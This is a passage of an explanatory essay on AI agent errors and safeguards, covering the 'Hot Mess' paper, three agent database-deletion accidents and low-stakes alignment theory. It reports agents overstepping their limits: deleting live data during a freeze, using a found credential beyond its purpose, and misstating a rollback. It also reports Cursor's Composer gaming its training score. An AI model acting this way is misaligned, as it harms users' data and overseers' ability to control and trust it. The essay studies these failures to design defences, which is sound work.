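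Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all current in summer 2025. They gave the models multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, real programming problems, and questions about AI safety, generally taking at least 30 samples per question. For the coding tasks, they applied the split above to a program's results on many tests. For multiple-choice questions, they used a similar split based on probabilities.

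They found that:

- *Longer reasoning* went with a larger share of error from variance, across all the tasks and models. When they divided the answers to each question at the median length, the longer answers were also more incoherent, although their accuracy was similar.
- *Larger models* made fewer errors overall, but there was no consistent relation between size and incoherence.
- *Difficulty* changed the effect of size. Among the Qwen3 models, larger ones were less incoherent on easy questions, but on the hardest questions incoherence stayed level or rose, with a lot of noise.

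They also trained small models to imitate a step-by-step mathematical search for the lowest point of a curve. As these models grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, which suggests they learned to aim for the lowest point faster than they learned to reach it consistently.

Hägele and colleagues suggest from these results that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a goal the AI wasn't trained to pursue. In their example, an AI intends to run a nuclear plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. They conclude that flaws in the training goals themselves deserve relatively more attention. These include reward hacking, in which an AI earns a high score without doing what its designers intended.

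### Objections to the Hot Mess argument

In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM, a writer on AI safety, objects to the paper's framing. In ordinary English, "incoherent" suggests confusion. Under the paper's definition, a model that makes only a few tiny errors is highly incoherent if those errors vary, while a rock is perfectly coherent. RobertM also argues that the results on model size are too mixed to support conclusions about much more capable systems, and that bias caused by a lack of ability differs from bias caused by a wrong aim.

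This last objection matters most for telling mistakes from misalignment. A shop agent that always took "the old test environment" to mean the older database would show bias but no variance, even though it was trying to do what the developer wanted. A misaligned agent could show variance by changing its methods. One commenter pointed out that the best strategy in some games is to act at random, so an ideal player would count as incoherent.

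A defender of the paper replied that varying errors still count slightly against a wrong goal, though the defender called this evidence extremely weak. A capable agent with a wrong goal should usually know the best way to pursue it, and so should go wrong in similar ways each time. One of the paper's authors agreed in the discussion that "coherence" had caused confusion, proposed "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name, and accepted that some of the writing had overstated what the results imply for alignment.

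Critics have also questioned the inference that longer reasoning makes a model more erratic. Harder questions invite longer reasoning, so Hägele and colleagues compared long and short answers to the same question. But a question may have only one answer that a short argument can make plausible, and several that a long argument can. The correlation between length and variation would then be real, but it would result from the question itself rather than from the model thinking for longer.

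Another criticism is that a single measure of incoherence, based on how much an agent's answers vary, combines failures that need different remedies. An agent might lose track of an instruction it read hours earlier, in which case repeating the instruction just before the decision should help. It might never look for an easily found fact, as when the shop's agent never checked which database was live, and would then need a prompt or training to check. Or it might have all the facts and weigh them badly. Researchers could separate these cases by repeating failed runs with the lost instruction restored or a chance to check added, and seeing which failures disappear.

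### Asking again and acting again

When a model's answers vary, asking it several times can help. Suppose a model correctly identifies the live database 80% of the time, and its errors are independent. The majority answer from five attempts would then be right about 94% of the time. Hägele and colleagues tried a similar method with o4-mini, averaging up to 32 answers to each science question. Variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, while bias stayed the same.

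Averaging the results of repeated attempts doesn't work for actions that change the world. If an agent deletes the wrong database on its first run, four correct runs afterwards don't bring it back. Even where an action does no permanent harm, the next attempt starts from a changed situation, so it isn't a fresh sample of the same task.

The company can still ask five times *before* the deletion, and let the command run only if the answers agree. This works for a decision that someone has recognised as important, but an agent may make hundreds of smaller choices before it, and sampling each one several times would be slow and expensive. Repeated sampling also doesn't correct bias, because every sample comes from the same model. If the database names mislead the model every time, all five answers will be wrong, and their agreement will be falsely reassuring.

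### The gap between attempted and dependable tasks

Better agents may keep making many mistakes because people give them harder work. When an agent can reliably do an hour's work, its owner has a reason to try it on a day's work, which saves more labour. Hägele and colleagues expect more powerful models to take on longer and more complex tasks. Usage already seems to be moving in this direction, as the longest stretches for which Anthropic's coding agent works without interruption nearly doubled in about three months.

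Because the chance of an error compounds over longer jobs, a gap could persist between the length of job an agent attempts and the length it completes reliably, even as agents improve. Suppose an agent errs at a constant rate and completes half of its eight-hour jobs. It would complete 90% of jobs lasting about 73 minutes, and 99% of jobs lasting about seven minutes. If a new model makes half as many errors per hour, all these lengths double, so the agent completes 99% of 14-minute jobs. But if its owner then assigns it sixteen-hour jobs instead of eight-hour ones, half of them still fail. With 99% success as the standard for reliability, the gap has grown from just under eight hours to just under sixteen.

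Real agents don't err at a constant rate, so the exact figures mean little, but the argument only assumes that people ask more of agents about as fast as agents improve. Whether the failures do more harm depends on what an agent can access or change during the longer jobs. For example, a failed sixteen-hour migration of a company's customer records could be a disaster, while a failed literature review of the same length would waste time.

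People don't have to raise their demands like this. The shop's test environments don't get harder to clean up each year, so a company that keeps an agent on that one job would get the full benefit of a better model. It could also choose jobs well within what the agent handles dependably. And agents might improve faster than people's demands grow, especially if they learn to recognise the jobs they are likely to fail and hand them back. Repeated success rose between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, which shows that dependability can improve quickly.

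That rise doesn't refute the argument, because both models did the same 507 tasks, while the argument is about the tasks people actually delegate, which change as the models do. To refute it, researchers would have to follow real work through several generations of agents and find that serious errors per job kept falling even as jobs grew longer and agents got wider access. The argument would also be much weaker if, on newly delegated kinds of work, agents succeeded in every run almost as often as they succeeded in at least one, or if they declined most of the jobs they would have got wrong. Companies have much of the necessary data in their agents' logs, but they would need to record the harm from each failure as well as whether the job was finished.

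## What have accidents with deployed agents had in common?

Coding agents have deleted live data much as the agent did in the invented example of the shop's order book. Three such accidents, in July 2025, April 2026 and July 2026, are publicly documented in enough detail to reconstruct. None involved an attacker, and none of the tasks called for deleting live data. The people affected and the companies whose software they used disagree on some points, mostly about whose safeguard was missing.

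### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin founded SaaStr, a community for people in the business-software industry. He was building an app for its members on Replit, a platform where users describe the program they want and an agent writes it. By SaaStr's account, the work had taken nine days and more than 100 hours.

At the time, Replit used a single database for previews, testing and the live app, as heise online's *Artificial intelligence* explains. The agent therefore had access to the app's live records. Lemkin assumed that development work had its own database, so he didn't realise this.

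Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a temporary ban on any changes, and had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. During the freeze, the agent ran database queries that came back empty, then deleted 1,206 records about executives and at least 1,196 company profiles.

The agent wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns an app to an earlier saved state, would not work. Replit's introductory guide, which The Stack quotes, described a rollback that covered database changes, and Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin got the data back. According to heise online, the records were real but the app was a demo, and Lemkin lost about 100 hours of work because of the accident.

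If the agent had been working in a separate development database, the same commands would have destroyed only test records. Replit's chief executive announced this separation within days, and according to Replit's documentation, the agent's sessions now connect to the development database automatically. Lemkin also wanted a freeze that the agent could not override. SaaStr says that Replit had no way to enforce one. Replit later promised a planning-only mode, in which the agent can discuss changes but not make them, but SaaStr doubts that this would enforce a freeze.

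### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use for bookings, payments and vehicle records. On 24 April 2026, the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in the company's staging environment, a test copy of the system. It ran into a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider.

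To do this, the agent searched for a credential and found one in an unrelated file. Crane, the founder of PocketOS, explains in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that he had created the credential to add and remove web domains. It also allowed its holder to delete live data.

When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. But the volume held the live database. The deletion took nine seconds and also erased the backups that Crane knew about.

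The next morning, customers arrived to collect their cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane restored a three-month-old copy and spent the day helping the firms reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, puts the outage at 30 hours.

Railway eventually recovered all the data. Abdelwahab, giving the company's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, writes that Railway keeps extra copies at another site in case a data centre fails, even for customers who have not set up backups.

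The two accounts conflict over the credential. Crane writes that every Railway credential of this kind carried full powers. Abdelwahab lists narrower ones, limited to a single workspace, project or environment, and says this one had the widest scope because Railway's process for creating it didn't make the choice obvious. They agree the credential could do far more than manage domains.

A narrower credential might not have been enough, though. The ones Abdelwahab lists limit where they work, rather than which operations they allow. If Crane needed to change the live service's domains, even a well-chosen credential would probably have given access to the live environment, and might have allowed deletions there too. A delay would have been a more reliable safeguard. Railway already held deletions for 48 hours when a person requested them from its dashboard, but carried them out immediately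 when a program made the same request. It has since applied the delay to both.

### A comparison website, July 2026

The third accident happened on a personal website. Antipov (2026) retells a developer's Reddit post about it in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"). The developer was reworking the site's comparison pages and had connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the live database. The agent had permission to run commands and to repair the database's structure and contents on its own.

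The agent used Prisma, a tool for managing the structure of databases. One Prisma command compares two versions of a database's structure. To do this, it may need a scratch database, which it wipes before replaying the recorded history of changes. The agent gave the live database's address as the scratch database, so Prisma wiped the live database and began to rebuild it from an outdated history.

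This reset all 22 tables, including the site's users, reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools. Two tables disappeared because the old history didn't contain them. The agent then stopped to check for damage and told the developer plainly what it had done. Backups and other sources held most of the information, but the developer had to rebuild the site and fill in the rest.

A separate test database would have contained this accident, and so would read-only credentials for the live one. An approval gate, which requires a person to accept an action before it runs, might not have contained it. The command's name, "migrate diff", sounds like a harmless comparison, and a busy person could easily have approved it without checking the address that came with it.

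In *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, a post on Prisma's blog, Madden (2026) argues that accidents like these are failures of tools rather than agents. Prisma says the tool's next version has no scratch database and no reset command. The post is partly an advertisement for that version, but its argument seems right for this case, because a tired person could also have pasted in the wrong address and the tool would still have wiped the database.

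### A television season that no agent deleted

In October 2026 the Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet*, citing unnamed sources, reported that an AI agent had deleted the finished edit of a reality series, *The Challenge Sverige*, from its production company's server. International outlets picked up the story within a day or so. Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026) reported that hundreds of days of work had been lost, and *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show* (Gil, 2026) reported that the premiere had moved from 22 November to 2027.

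Priestley (2026) reports in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* that the broadcaster, TV4, investigated and found that a person's mistake had caused the loss of the series and that no AI was involved. A backup had also failed. The raw footage survived, so the producers could edit the season again.

No agent caused this accident, but the loss looks just like those in the other cases, and it delayed the series for longer than PocketOS was out of action. A working backup would have helped whether a person or an agent deleted the data.

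### What the three accidents share

The agents got access without breaking into anything. One worked in a database that served both testing and the live app, another found a powerful credential in a file, and the third had a direct connection that its user had set up. At PocketOS and on the comparison website, the agent also mistook a live system for a test or scratch one, as the shop's agent did.

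Users who had set limits had done so through instructions to the agent, as Lemkin did with his freeze. PocketOS had safety rules in its project settings, and Cursor adds its own, but no software checked the deletion against these rules before it ran. Crane concludes that such instructions are "advisory, not enforcing".

The deletion at PocketOS was also too quick for anyone to interrupt, since it took only nine seconds. People can sometimes step in when damage builds up more slowly. 404 Media's *Meta Director of AI Safety* describes how the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab had to scramble to stop an agent from deleting her inbox, which she called a "rookie mistake".

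In all three cases, much or all of the data came back because the agent's command hadn't destroyed every copy. But Lemkin and Crane both believed at first that their data was gone. The agent had told Lemkin so. Crane could no longer see any recent backups, because Railway's system had made them look unavailable, and more than 30 hours after the deletion Railway still couldn't say whether recovery was possible. Much of the harm at PocketOS came from this delay. The bookings were eventually restored from the off-site copy, but too late for the rental clerks who needed them on Saturday morning.

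### Mistake or disregard?

All three accidents appear to have been mistakes, since nothing suggests that the agents intended or foresaw the harm. But the agents at Replit and PocketOS did things their instructions appeared to forbid. Crane cites a similar complaint about Cursor from December 2025, in which a user told the agent not to run anything. The agent acknowledged the instruction and then ran more commands. A member of Cursor's team attributed the episode to a bug in the mode that was supposed to restrict the agent.

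An agent might break a rule because it has lost track of it, which is plausible after 100 hours of work. It might also judge that the rule doesn't apply. The rule that the PocketOS agent quoted afterwards banned destructive commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code. Deleting a storage volume is not a git command, although a sensible reader would see that the same caution applied. Finally, an agent might put finishing the task ahead of following the rule, which would be closer to an alignment failure. The public record doesn't settle which of these happened in either case.

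The agents' own explanations don't help much. Press coverage gave a lot of attention to the "confessions", in which the Replit agent wrote that it had panicked and the PocketOS agent listed the principles it had violated. But a language model asked why it did something writes a plausible answer based on the conversation so far, which may not describe what caused the action. The Replit agent was also wrong about the rollback, which is a reason to doubt the rest of its explanation.

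SaaStr says that the agent "lied" about the rollback and tried to conceal the deletion, but also that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups. I think the agent's claim about the rollback is at least as likely to have been an honest error as a lie. Lemkin told Fortune that he should have challenged the claim instead of relying on it.

### Counting irreversible actions

Individual cases don't show how common such accidents are. The 0.8% of tool calls that Anthropic's study classed as irreversible doesn't measure this either, since most of those actions presumably did no harm.

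Even if few calls are irreversible, a long job can be likely to include one. At a rate of 0.8%, spread evenly across calls, a job of 100 calls would have a 55% chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰). But irreversible calls probably cluster in certain kinds of work, such as writing to customers, so many long jobs will contain none.

It is also hard to tell from an agent's request alone whether anyone can undo the action. At Railway, a deletion was reversible for 48 hours if someone made it from the dashboard but supposedly final if a program made it, yet the company eventually reversed the agent's deletion.

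The study found safeguards behind 80% of calls, but this figure needs similar care because it covers anything from a strict permission to a limit that fails when it is needed. PocketOS had written safety rules and used a tool whose maker advertised protection against destructive commands, so its agent might well have counted as having a safeguard.

People were also less involved in harder work, taking part in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. New users of Anthropic's coding agent let it run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those who have run around 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. Experienced users do interrupt more often, in about 9% of the agent's turns compared with 5% for newer users, which suggests that they are watching the work. But watching works best against mistakes that take minutes to unfold, and it would not have saved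 PocketOS's database.

### What incident records leave out

Public databases record accidents individually. The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page lists five reports on the Replit case, and its *Railway API* page lists three on PocketOS. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage without an attacker. Cyera sells security software for AI, so it benefits if the problem looks large, but the count is a reason to look beyond the few cases that made headlines.

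To turn such a count into an accident rate, we would need to know how much work agents did in the same period. Those 188 accidents would mean that about one job in 5,300 went badly wrong if agents did a million jobs, but only one in 5.3 million if they did a billion. For the same reason, a rising count doesn't show that agents are getting more dangerous. If accidents doubled while the amount of work tripled, the rate would have fallen by a third.

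Dramatic accidents are also overrepresented in the records. A deleted database gets noticed within minutes and makes a good headline, whereas an agent that enters slightly wrong prices for a month may never be recorded. In the simulated airline tests by Rabanser and colleagues, wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation, yet the best-known accidents are nearly all deletions by coding agents. Part of the reason may be that agents are often used for software engineering, which accounts for almost half of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample.

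Safeguards that work are recorded even less often. When a server refuses an agent's request to delete a live database, it returns an error message that nobody reports. Recorded accidents will therefore tend to show missing safeguards, even if many companies with the same gaps have had no accidents. To measure how much a safeguard helps, researchers would need to compare accident rates among similar companies with and without it. The three reconstructions show only where a particular limit would have stopped each command.

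Reports of these accidents can get even basic facts wrong. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry with an AI-generated summary, lists "significant data loss", although Railway says that PocketOS recovered everything. Mallett writes that Anthropic operates Cursor, but Anthropic only supplied the model. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports an allegation from September 2026 that Anthropic's coding agent deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds, but the developer has since removed the Reddit post behind it. The Swedish television story, as first reported, described an agent accident that never happened, so a database entry made that day would have been wrong.

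The table leaves out the September allegation and includes the television season only for comparison.

| Accident | Separation of test and live data | Check or delay before deletion | Backup that survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Missing: one database served both | Missing: the freeze was only an instruction | Yes, though the agent denied it |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Missing: a credential in a file opened live data | Missing for programs, present in the dashboard | Yes, off-site, but the customer didn't know |
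| Comparison website, July 2026 | Missing: the agent was connected to the live database | Missing | In part |
| Television season, October 2026 (human error) | Not reported | Not reported | No: the backup failed |

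## Why does limiting an agent's actions reduce harm?

In each of the three accidents, a single command did nearly all the damage. Many other agent mistakes waste only a few minutes or a few dollars. Because harm is spread so unevenly across mistakes, a company can often prevent most of it by blocking one or two actions, even if the agent makes mistakes almost as often as before.

### Probability times severity

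The EU's AI Act, as reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines risk as a combination of how probable a harm is and how severe it would be. The simplest way to combine the two is to multiply them for each possible error and add up the results:

expected harm = p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + p₃s₃ + …

Here p is the chance of a particular error and s is the harm it would do. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) point out in *CASEL* that this sum holds even if the errors aren't independent, which matters because agents' errors tend to cluster.

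Making an agent more reliable lowers the probability of errors, and a good backup reduces the harm that some errors cause. Removing an action from the agent's options makes every error that consists of taking that action impossible, whatever the agent's reason for taking it.

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions and makes 100 errors. Ninety-nine of them cost $10 each, and the other, a deletion, costs $100,000.

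| | Minor errors | Deletion | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 99 × $10 = $990 | $100,000 | $100,990 |
| Half the error rate | $495 | half as likely: $50,000 | $50,495 |
| Deletion blocked | $990 | $0 | $990 |

Blocking the deletion removes 99% of the harm, even though the agent still makes 99 of its 100 errors. To reduce harm as much through reliability alone, the company would need an agent that made errors about a hundredth as often.

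Blocking an action also removes its expected harm when nobody knows how likely an error is. This matters because a good record is weak evidence about rare events. Suppose an agent had taken 10,000 actions without a wrongful deletion. By a standard statistical rule, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000 (at 95% confidence, if the errors are independent). At $100,000 per deletion, that allows for up to $300,000 of expected harm over the next 10,000 actions.

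The argument fails if another action has the same effect. An agent that can't delete a database may still be able to overwrite it or delete the disk that holds it. If the agent found another way to do this in 30% of cases, the expected harm would be $30,990 instead of $990. The company therefore has to prevent the loss of the live data, not just block one command that causes it.

Expected harm can also understate the case for blocking an action, because it treats 10,000 losses of $10 as equal to one loss of $100,000. A small shop might absorb the small losses over a year but go bankrupt from the single large one.

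### When a ban costs more than it saves

So far, the company has had no use for the deletions. Now suppose that 100 of the agent's jobs require a deletion and that each job is worth $2,000. A ban on deletions would then prevent $100,000 of harm, but the company would lose $200,000 of useful work.

The company could also use an approval gate. Say that each review costs $50, and that the reviewer approves every legitimate deletion and catches 90% of the wrongful ones. With 100 legitimate requests and one wrongful one, the sums are:

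| | Value of deletions | Cost of reviews | Expected harm | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | $200,000 | $0 | $100,990 | $99,010 |
| Ban | $0 | $0 | $990 | −$990 |
| Approval gate | $200,000 | 101 × $50 = $5,050 | $990 + $10,000 = $10,990 | $183,960 |

The gate wins easily, and it would still win if the reviewer wrongly refused five of the legitimate requests, which would cost another $10,000. But the best choice depends on how often the company needs the action. With five or fewer legitimate deletions, the ban is cheapest, because the gate still lets through $10,000 of expected harm. Above about 1,800, reviewing them all would cost more than the harm it prevents. (This assumes that there is still only one wrongful request, and that a reviewer facing 1,800 requests stays as alert as one facing 100.)

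Economists have a general test for whether to keep an option. Ronald Heiner, in *The Origin of Predictable Behavior*, a paper from 1983, argued that people follow simple rules because they can't reliably tell when a more specialised action is right. Langlois (1986), in *Coherence and Flexibility*, sets out the condition for keeping an action:

πrg − (1 − π)wℓ > 0

In this formula, π is the probability that the occasion is right for the action. The agent takes the action with probability r on a right occasion and w on a wrong one. Taking it gains g on a right occasion and loses ℓ on a wrong one.

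In the example, deletion is right on 100 of the 10,000 occasions, so the expected gain is 0.01 × 1 × $2,000, or $20 per occasion. The agent also deletes on one of the 9,900 wrong occasions, for an expected loss of 0.99 × 1/9,900 × $100,000, or $10 per occasion. The gain exceeds the loss, so having no limit is better than the ban. If the agent made three wrong deletions, the expected loss would be $30 and the ban would be better.

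A more reliable agent has a lower w, so actions that a company rightly banned for last year's model may pass the test for this year's. In Heiner's argument, a less predictable environment raises w, so fewer actions pass.

Restriction helps in this example because the agent acts on bad guesses. *Optimally Biased Expertise* (2022) models a case where it doesn't help, in which an owner delegates a decision to an expert who chooses how much to find out before acting. Ruling out an action can make the expert investigate more, but that benefit never exceeds the loss from cases where the forbidden action was the right one. The owner in this model therefore can't do better than to leave every option open. However, the expert in the model takes its own uncertainty into account, whereas the shop's agent guessed which database was "old" as if a wrong guess would do no harm.

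### Checking the costly actions

A company can't review everything an agent does, so it has to decide which actions to check. Zhang and colleagues compared several rules for making this decision in a simulation. Their own rule estimates how likely each tool call is to be wrong and how much harm it would do. It then selects whether to run the call directly, verify it, try it in a sandbox or ask a person, based on which option gives the lowest total of remaining harm, computing use and interruption.

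In a simulation of 6,000 tasks of 20 actions each, repeated 20 times, 32.8% of tasks included at least one seriously harmful error when no actions were checked. Checking the actions most likely to be wrong cut this to 14.8%. The proposed rule, which also weighs the consequences of an error, cut it to 7.0% with the same amount of computation. It completed slightly fewer tasks without any error (47.0% against 48.8%) because it let more minor mistakes through.

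A simpler rule, which multiplied probability by consequence and checked the calls with the highest results, did slightly better still, at 5.8%, but sent 45% more calls to a person. So in this simulation the elaborate rule mainly saved people's time. A cap on the total risk of a task worsened the figure from 7.0% to 11.8%, because once a task reached the cap, the system used its checks on whatever calls came next, even harmless ones.

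Zhang and colleagues assumed how well each check works, for example that human approval stops 96% of errors. Their results therefore rank ways of allocating checks and don't predict how much harm a real company would avoid.

Checking every dangerous action can be cheap if few actions are dangerous. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of tool calls are irreversible. At that rate, requiring approval for every irreversible call would mean about 80 approvals per 10,000 calls, which would cost $4,000 at $50 per approval.

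### Low-stakes alignment

The expected-harm sum treats the agent as fixed, but developers can also retrain an agent on its errors. In 2021 Christiano described the conditions under which this is enough. In a *low-stakes* setting, people care very little about any small number of decisions and care only about how the AI behaves on average over a long period. The definition has three quantities:

- T is the number of decisions the AI makes.
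- ρ (the Greek letter rho) is the stakes per decision. Take any decision and compare two things the AI could do. For each, work out the expected value of everything that follows, assuming that the AI is aligned from the next decision onwards. ρ is the largest such difference that can arise.
- k is the correction delay. Developers can train the AI on everything that has happened up to one decision before it makes the decision k steps later.

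The assumption about later decisions ensures that errors aren't counted against the decisions that came before them. It also means ρ includes lasting damage. If a deletion leaves the company $100,000 worse off even when the agent behaves perfectly from then on, ρ is at least $100,000.

Because ρ is a maximum, one destructive action determines its value for the whole deployment. In the worked example, blocking the deletion lowers ρ from $100,000 to $10, if we count only the harm from errors. Preventing half of the $10 errors instead would leave ρ at $100,000. The gate that catches 90% of wrongful deletions lowers ρ to about $10,000, because ρ is calculated from expected values.

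Christiano aims for the AI's total result to fall short of an aligned model's by at most a constant times ρk√T, where the constant doesn't depend on ρ, k or T.

In the simplest case, k = 1, we can derive this bound by starting with a run in which every decision is aligned and replacing those decisions with the AI's actual ones, one at a time from the beginning. Each replacement changes the result by the difference between the aligned choice and the actual one, with aligned behaviour afterwards. The total shortfall is the sum of these T differences, each at most ρ, so it can't exceed ρT.

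In online learning, the mathematical study of systems that learn as they go, the shortfall against the best alternative is called *regret*. For a well-behaved class of problems, a standard training method that adjusts the model slightly after each result keeps total regret over T rounds on the order of √T rather than T, so the model keeps making mistakes, but less and less often.

When stakes are low, developers can let an agent mishandle a situation unlike anything in its training, such as a database with an unusual name, then add the result to its training data and wait for it to adapt. If one error could ruin the company, they would have to anticipate every such situation. Low stakes therefore leave them with the task of finding a good training objective, meaning the score that training pushes the model to raise. Christiano introduced the low-stakes setting to separate this task from the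 rest of the alignment problem.

The coding company Cursor runs something close to this. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) describes a model that suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. The company needs 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next round of training, so k is roughly 25 to 33 million requests. That is a long delay, but ρ is tiny because a user can ignore a bad suggestion. If each bad suggestion wasted a tenth of a cent of the user's time, a version that was wrong on every request would waste only $25,000 to $33,000 before the next update. The retrained model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher.

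### Trading smaller stakes for faster correction

Dividing the bound by T gives the average loss per decision, which is on the order of ρk/√T. With the constant factor set to 1, some examples are:

| ρ | k | T | Bound on total loss | Per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 100 | 1 million | $1,000,000 | $1.00 |
| $1 | 100 | 1 million | $100,000 | $0.10 |
| $10 | 10 | 1 million | $100,000 | $0.10 |
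| $10 | 100 | 100 million | $10,000,000 | $0.10 |

Cutting the stakes to a tenth improves the bound as much as correcting errors ten times sooner. A company can therefore restrict an agent more if it can't notice errors quickly, or work on noticing them faster if further restriction would make the agent useless. Waiting for the agent to learn is a poor substitute, because the same improvement takes a hundred times as many decisions.

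The bound ρk√T is informative only when T, the number of decisions, is larger than k², because total loss can't exceed ρT anyway. With a delay of k = 100, that means more than 10,000 decisions.

An agent's error can take a long time to produce a visible symptom. In the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the original error came at a median of 18% of the way through, and the median gap between the error and a visible symptom was 67% of the run. In a 100-step run, the agent would make 67 more decisions after the error before a symptom appeared.

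The one-for-one trade is also a simplification. *A Reduction from Delayed to Immediate Feedback for Online Convex Optimization* (Ryabchenko, Attias and Roy, 2026) cites a 2002 result that, for a fixed delay, the best achievable regret grows with the square root of the delay. The textbook *Online Learning* (2019) derives the same rate. Christiano's bound is still valid, but it can be tightened to the order of ρ√(kT). Halving ρ lowers this tighter bound as much as cutting k to a quarter, which favours restriction.

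The simple product ρk is still useful because it gives the most a company can lose between the start of a fault and its correction. Suppose an agent begins to misprice every order by up to $10, and staff catch it after 100 orders. The loss is at most $1,000, and halving either the largest possible error or the number of orders halves that maximum. This reasoning doesn't depend on a theory of learning, so it also applies when staff stop the agent or undo its work instead of retraining it.

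A bound on total loss doesn't limit when the losses occur. In the discussion *“Max out the regret during training” is extremely infeasible*, one participant points out that a model whose regret so far is 1,000 below the bound could get the next 1,000 questions wrong without exceeding it. Such a bound supports claims about average performance, but it doesn't guarantee that the next decisions will be good.

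### What the bound assumes

Christiano's argument needs a training objective that rewards the right behaviour. Cursor's larger coding model, Composer, shows how this can go wrong. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company can release a retrained version as often as every five hours. At first, the training process discarded examples in which the model had made an invalid tool call, so the model learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail to avoid a bad score. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because it wasn't penalised for code it hadn't written. Retraining reinforced both habits until staff noticed them and changed the scoring.

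Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, add a term for this problem. If even a well-trained AI gets up to a share ε′ of cases wrong, the bound becomes:

ρk√T + ρε′T

The new term grows in proportion to T, so more experience can't reduce the loss per decision below ρε′. If ρ is $10 and ε′ is 1%, that minimum is 10 cents. Faster retraining doesn't lower it, because the new term doesn't include k. Restricting the agent's actions does, because it reduces ρ, which multiplies both terms. Lowering the stakes and retraining faster are therefore no longer interchangeable when the objective is flawed.

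The √T result also holds only for *convex* problems, in which the graph of the error is shaped like a single bowl, so going downhill always leads towards the lowest point. Training a neural network isn't a convex problem, and Christiano acknowledged that such a bound would be hard to prove for neural networks. He expected them to behave similarly as long as training can find an aligned model about as easily as an unaligned one, and he thought the experiments he knew of were broadly consistent with this. That is a reasonable guess, but the bound is still only a guide to what matters and doesn't guarantee anything about a real agent.

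The bound also leaves out the cost of the restrictions, because it compares the agent with an aligned model working under the same limits. If a company bans deletions, the aligned model can't delete anything either, so the $200,000 of lost work doesn't count as regret. A company could make its agent almost useless and still get an excellent bound, so it has to calculate separately whether the ban and the gate are worth their cost.

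Finally, an agent must not be able to cause a large, irreversible loss with a single decision. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) illustrates the difficulty with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". An agent has two actions and can't tell which one leads to high rewards forever and which to low rewards forever. It can only find out by choosing, so no learning method can guarantee a good result. Some theories avoid the problem by judging the agent only on how well it does in the situation it has reached. An agent in Hell then counts as a success, because nothing it could do there would be any better.

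Buhl and colleagues address irreversible loss by restricting how an AI research agent is deployed. The agent works in an offline data centre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back a single research paper. Staff then reset the data centre. Buhl and colleagues argue that the agent would need many bad actions to cause serious harm in this setting, and they accept that the argument fails where a few would be enough. Even in a low-stakes setting, many small bad decisions can add up to harm if nobody recognises them as bad.

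Plaut and colleagues have the agent ask a mentor for help in unfamiliar situations. They prove that if the agent can apply what it learns in one situation to similar ones, then how far it falls short of the mentor on average and the share of decisions on which it asks for help can both shrink towards zero. This condition matters because an earlier paper, *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024), shows that, in general, an agent facing irreparable mistakes must either ask constantly or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. The exception is when the mentor's way of deciding is simple enough to learn.

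This method relies on the agent recognising that a situation is unfamiliar. The shop's agent did not detect anything unusual, so it would not have asked, but an approval gate would still have held its deletion request.

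## Which limits can be set from outside the agent, and what do they cost?

A limit that people set from outside the agent doesn't rely on the agent's judgement. An approval gate, for example, can hold a harmful request even when the agent notices nothing unusual. Most such limits apply two of the eight principles that Saltzer and Schroeder listed in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) for protecting information on shared computers.

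### Least privilege and denial by default

*Least privilege* means giving programs and users only the permissions their jobs require. Saltzer and Schroeder valued it mainly because it limits the damage from accidents and errors. It also makes accidents easier to investigate. If only one program can delete the live database, staff know which program to check when the database is deleted.

*Denial by default* means refusing any request that no rule permits, rather than allowing everything that no rule forbids. If a company forgets to permit something its agent needs, the agent gets stuck and someone soon fixes the omission. When everything is allowed by default, a company that forgets to forbid something dangerous sees no problem until the agent does it. At PocketOS, for example, the rule against destructive git commands, even if strictly enforced, would not have stopped the agent from deleting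 the storage volume.

Another of the eight principles, *complete mediation*, requires a check on every access, whatever route it takes. Railway's 48-hour delay did not meet this requirement because it covered only deletions made through the dashboard.

Least privilege is harder to apply to an agent than to a payroll program, which does the same things every month. An agent chooses its steps as it works, so nobody can list in advance everything it will need. If the company guesses too narrowly, the agent keeps stopping, but if it guesses too widely, the agent can make mistakes using access the job didn't require.

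### Permissions, lists, isolation and caps

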